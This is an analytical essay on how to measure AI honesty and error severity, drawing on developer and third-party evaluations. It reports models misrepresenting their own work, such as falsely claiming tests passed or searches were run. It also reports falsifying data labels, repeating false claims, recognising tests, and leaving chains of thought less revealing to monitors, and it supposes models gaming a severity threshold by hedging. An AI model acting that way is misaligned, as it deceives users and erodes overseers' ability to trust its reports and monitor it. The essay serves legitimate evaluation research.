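hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ questions that the model did not answer correctly

This measure would be 99% for o4-mini (75 of 76) and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini (26 of 78) on the SimpleQA figures. It shows how often a model answers when it lacks the right answer. That is closer to honesty than a plain error rate, because a model cannot improve its score merely by learning more facts.

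The name "hallucination rate" is misleading for anyone who takes it to mean the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right and 8 wrong and abstains on 2, while another gets 20 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 60. The first model's hallucination rate is 80%, because it gave wrong answers to 8 of the 10 questions it didn't get right. The second model's rate is only 25% (20 of 80), though it gave more than twice as many wrong answers.

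The rate also counts every wrong answer as a guess. A model that is sincerely mistaken about 8 questions gets the same 80% as one that bluffed on all 8. Rephrasing those questions and asking them again would help tell the two apart. The net score is limited in another way, since it would be the same whether a model's errors were about songs or drugs.

### False reports about the model's own work

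The hardest part of a belief-based test is finding out what the model believes. This is easier when the model makes a claim about what it has just done. If it reports that all the tests passed but it never ran them, the evaluator can find this out by checking the log. A model can still misread its own log, but the evaluator doesn't have to infer what it knew about the outside world.

OpenAI ran tests like this for GPT-5. It counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's actions or internal reasoning.

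| Situation | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding task with an obstacle the model cannot overcome | 47% | 17% | down 64% |
| A web search tool that is broken | 61% | 11% | down 82% |
| A question about an image that is missing | 87% | 9% | down 90% |
| Real conversations, checked by a monitoring model | 4.8% | 2.1% | down 56% |

OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on impossible coding tasks, broken tools and missing inputs, and rewarded it for admitting failure. The tests therefore resemble the training, which may be why the fall in real conversations was the smallest of the four. On AbstentionBench, a public set that includes unanswerable questions, the model correctly abstained 53% of the time, compared with 44% for o3, so its failure rate was only 16% lower than o3's.

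The monitoring model reads the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. On a set of labelled conversations, 81% of its flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. OpenAI notes that the flags mix relatively minor deception with more worrying kinds, so a 56% fall in flags does not show which kind became rarer.

OpenAI repeated the coding and search tests for GPT-6 Astra at the highest reasoning effort. Astra misrepresented its coding work 75% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol and failed to mention the broken search tool 90% less often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage dishonesty in its products, so the absolute rates would not apply to ordinary use.

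The definition of deception changes between evaluations, as the definition of a factual error does. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a switch, after the system card came out, to a stricter definition of deception in an impossible coding task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* adds two behaviours to the deception tests from GPT-5, one of which is using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

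#### What the 53% fall leaves out

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra's 53% fall in flags at severity 3 or above as roughly half. The figure comes from 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to earlier models. OpenAI had each model redo the final step with simulated tools, and a monitor graded the result.

| Flags | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 3 or above | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) | down 53% |
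| Severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks | down 30% |

The 95% interval for the 53% fall is about 30% to 69%, calculated with the approximate formula for rare errors. Counting all flags equally would give a fall of about 30%, because nearly every flag is low severity.

The 53% does not measure honesty, because a model can, for example, bypass security controls while describing its actions truthfully. OpenAI says misaligned behaviour is most often of low severity, and its examples are overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success. A threshold of 3 therefore excludes the most common kinds of dishonesty. For Astra, about 99.5% of flags fall below that threshold, though some of them concern conduct other than dishonesty.

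The fall at low severity is also harder to trust. The monitor judges the chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra's contains less incriminating information than Sol's. Concealed doubt might be visible only in the model's reasoning, whereas an unauthorized deletion would usually be visible in its actions. A less revealing chain of thought could therefore produce fewer flags without any gain in honesty.

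Astra also showed signs of recognizing a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding every task in which either model did so made the fall in severe flags slightly larger, at 57%. This helps to rule out the simplest version of the objection, though it misses any task in which a model recognized a test without writing that it had. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* raises a more speculative doubt. OpenAI released the models less than two months apart and may have trained them in similar ways, so Astra might be expected to share Sol's faults.

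### How much a harmless false report reveals

GPT-5.1 Thinking sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while telling users that it had searched for an answer. The sums could be right and the user might be no worse off, so a count that weights errors by harm would give the false claim of a search almost no weight.

A model's false report about its work may still be worth counting because of what it suggests about the model's behavior in other situations. OpenAI argues that a model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise, and that such deception is a plausible sign that the model generally tends to put finishing the task ahead of safety.

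How strongly a false report suggests that a model habitually covers up failures depends on how often models without that habit file one, not on how much harm the report does. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has the habit, and that a model with the habit would file a false report in 20% of broken-tool tests. If other models do so in 1% of tests, one false report raises the probability to 69%. If they do so in 10% of tests, through careless wording or a misread log, it rises only to 18%.

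The objection that counting harmless reports exaggerates rare slips rests mainly on that second figure. A monitor flagged about one in seven of Astra's tasks at severity 1 or 2. If each flag were strong evidence of a deceptive character, we would learn little from the next one.

Apollo Research's tests for the GPT-6 Astra card give the objection some support. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at the earlier rate. How often it falsified data apparently depended on the stakes, so its false reports in low-stakes tasks may be a poor guide to how it behaves when the stakes are higher.

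But Astra also repeated some of its false claims when a person asked about them, or withheld a correction, which does not look like carelessness. Apollo warned that because Astra often showed awareness of being tested, the low rates are not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

Low- and high-severity flags have moved together so far. GPT-6 Sol, another model in the family, had 36% fewer severe flags and 25% fewer low-severity flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Two related models are too few to show that one rate predicts the other. Until someone tests that across many models, it makes sense to publish the harmless false reports as a separate rate, because giving them zero weight discards evidence and counting them as dangerous errors overstates the danger.

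### What a threshold rewards

Training a model on a thresholded score could change which errors it makes without making it more reliable. Suppose a developer penalizes only errors graded 3.0 or above on the Errorquake scale. Lowering an error from 3.0 to 2.5 would remove the whole penalty, even though the error remains, and fully correcting a 2.5 error would make no difference to the score. The model might learn to move a wrong dose from the main answer to an aside, or to write that "some adults take up to 8 grams", and a reader could still follow that advice.

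Good evidence supports parts of this argument. Kalai and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring never makes abstaining the best choice. Amatya and colleagues saw a model learn to pad its answers when they rewarded it for supported claims. GPT-5 learned to admit failure more often when it was trained on impossible tasks, which shows that a reward can also improve behaviour.

None of these researchers trained a model against a severity threshold, so it is conjecture that errors would gather just below one. OpenAI's published factual-error results can't settle the question because they don't report minor errors separately. Astra's severe and low-severity flags both fell, but that doesn't rule out such a shift. Only 39 severe flags disappeared, and about 7,400 low-severity flags remain, so all 39 could have moved down a level without noticeably changing the low-severity total.

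Researchers could test the conjecture directly by training two copies of a model, one with a threshold and one with a penalty that rises smoothly with severity. Graders who did not know the threshold would then rate the severity of both copies' errors on a fine scale. If errors clustered just below the threshold only in the copy trained with it, that would be strong evidence for the conjecture.

A smooth penalty avoids the sudden jump in reward, but it can still teach a model to hedge everything. If hedged errors carry a smaller penalty than flat ones, the model can reduce its expected penalty by adding "may" or "possibly" to every claim. An evaluator can detect this by checking whether the claims a model hedges are wrong more often than the claims it states flatly.

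### Ways to report honesty and harm

Several kinds of report would keep consequence and honesty apart, and each costs more than a single percentage.

| What the developer publishes | What it adds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at every severity threshold | Shows whether serious errors fell along with minor ones | Needs large samples for the rare grades |
| Errors by severity and by how firmly the model stated them | Separates flat errors from hedged ones | Graders must judge two things, and some cells will be nearly empty |
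| Scores at several stated confidence targets | Shows whether the model holds back when it should | Needs several runs and suits short answers best |
| Wrong answers retested in other words | Separates likely guesses from stable mistakes | Multiplies the number of queries and misses lucky guesses |
| Statements that contradict elicited beliefs or the model's own logs | Finds knowing falsehoods | Needs carefully written prompts, and what counts as a belief is disputed |

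The table of severity by confidence is probably the best addition to an ordinary factuality test, because graders already read every claim. The numbers in this invented example are errors per 1,000 claims.

| Errors | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, hedged | 20 | 20 | no change |
| Minor, stated flatly | 60 | 30 | down 50% |
| Major, hedged | 10 | 5 | down 50% |
| Major, stated flatly | 10 | 15 | up 50% |
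| All errors | 100 | 70 | down 30% |
| All major errors | 20 | 20 | no change |

The developer could announce 30% fewer errors, while counting only errors above a severity threshold would show no change. Only the fourth row shows that users now get a larger number of serious errors without a warning. An evaluator would need to check roughly 10,000 claims from each model to be confident of that rise. With 1,000 claims, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about a third to more than a tripling.

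Such a table records how sure the model sounded, which may differ from how sure it was. The major errors in the fourth row could be sincere mistakes or bluffs. Asking the same questions in different words would help distinguish the two, and an evaluator could save work by retesting only the major errors and a random sample of the other answers, including correct ones.

Harm weights could also apply to lies alone, so that a lie about a dose counts 25 times as much as a lie about a date. The weighted score would estimate the damage a model's lies do, which a regulator or a hospital might well want to know. But it would measure dishonesty poorly, because a model could improve its score by lying just as often about less harmful things. A report that uses this score also needs to give the share of knowing falsehoods with every lie counted once.
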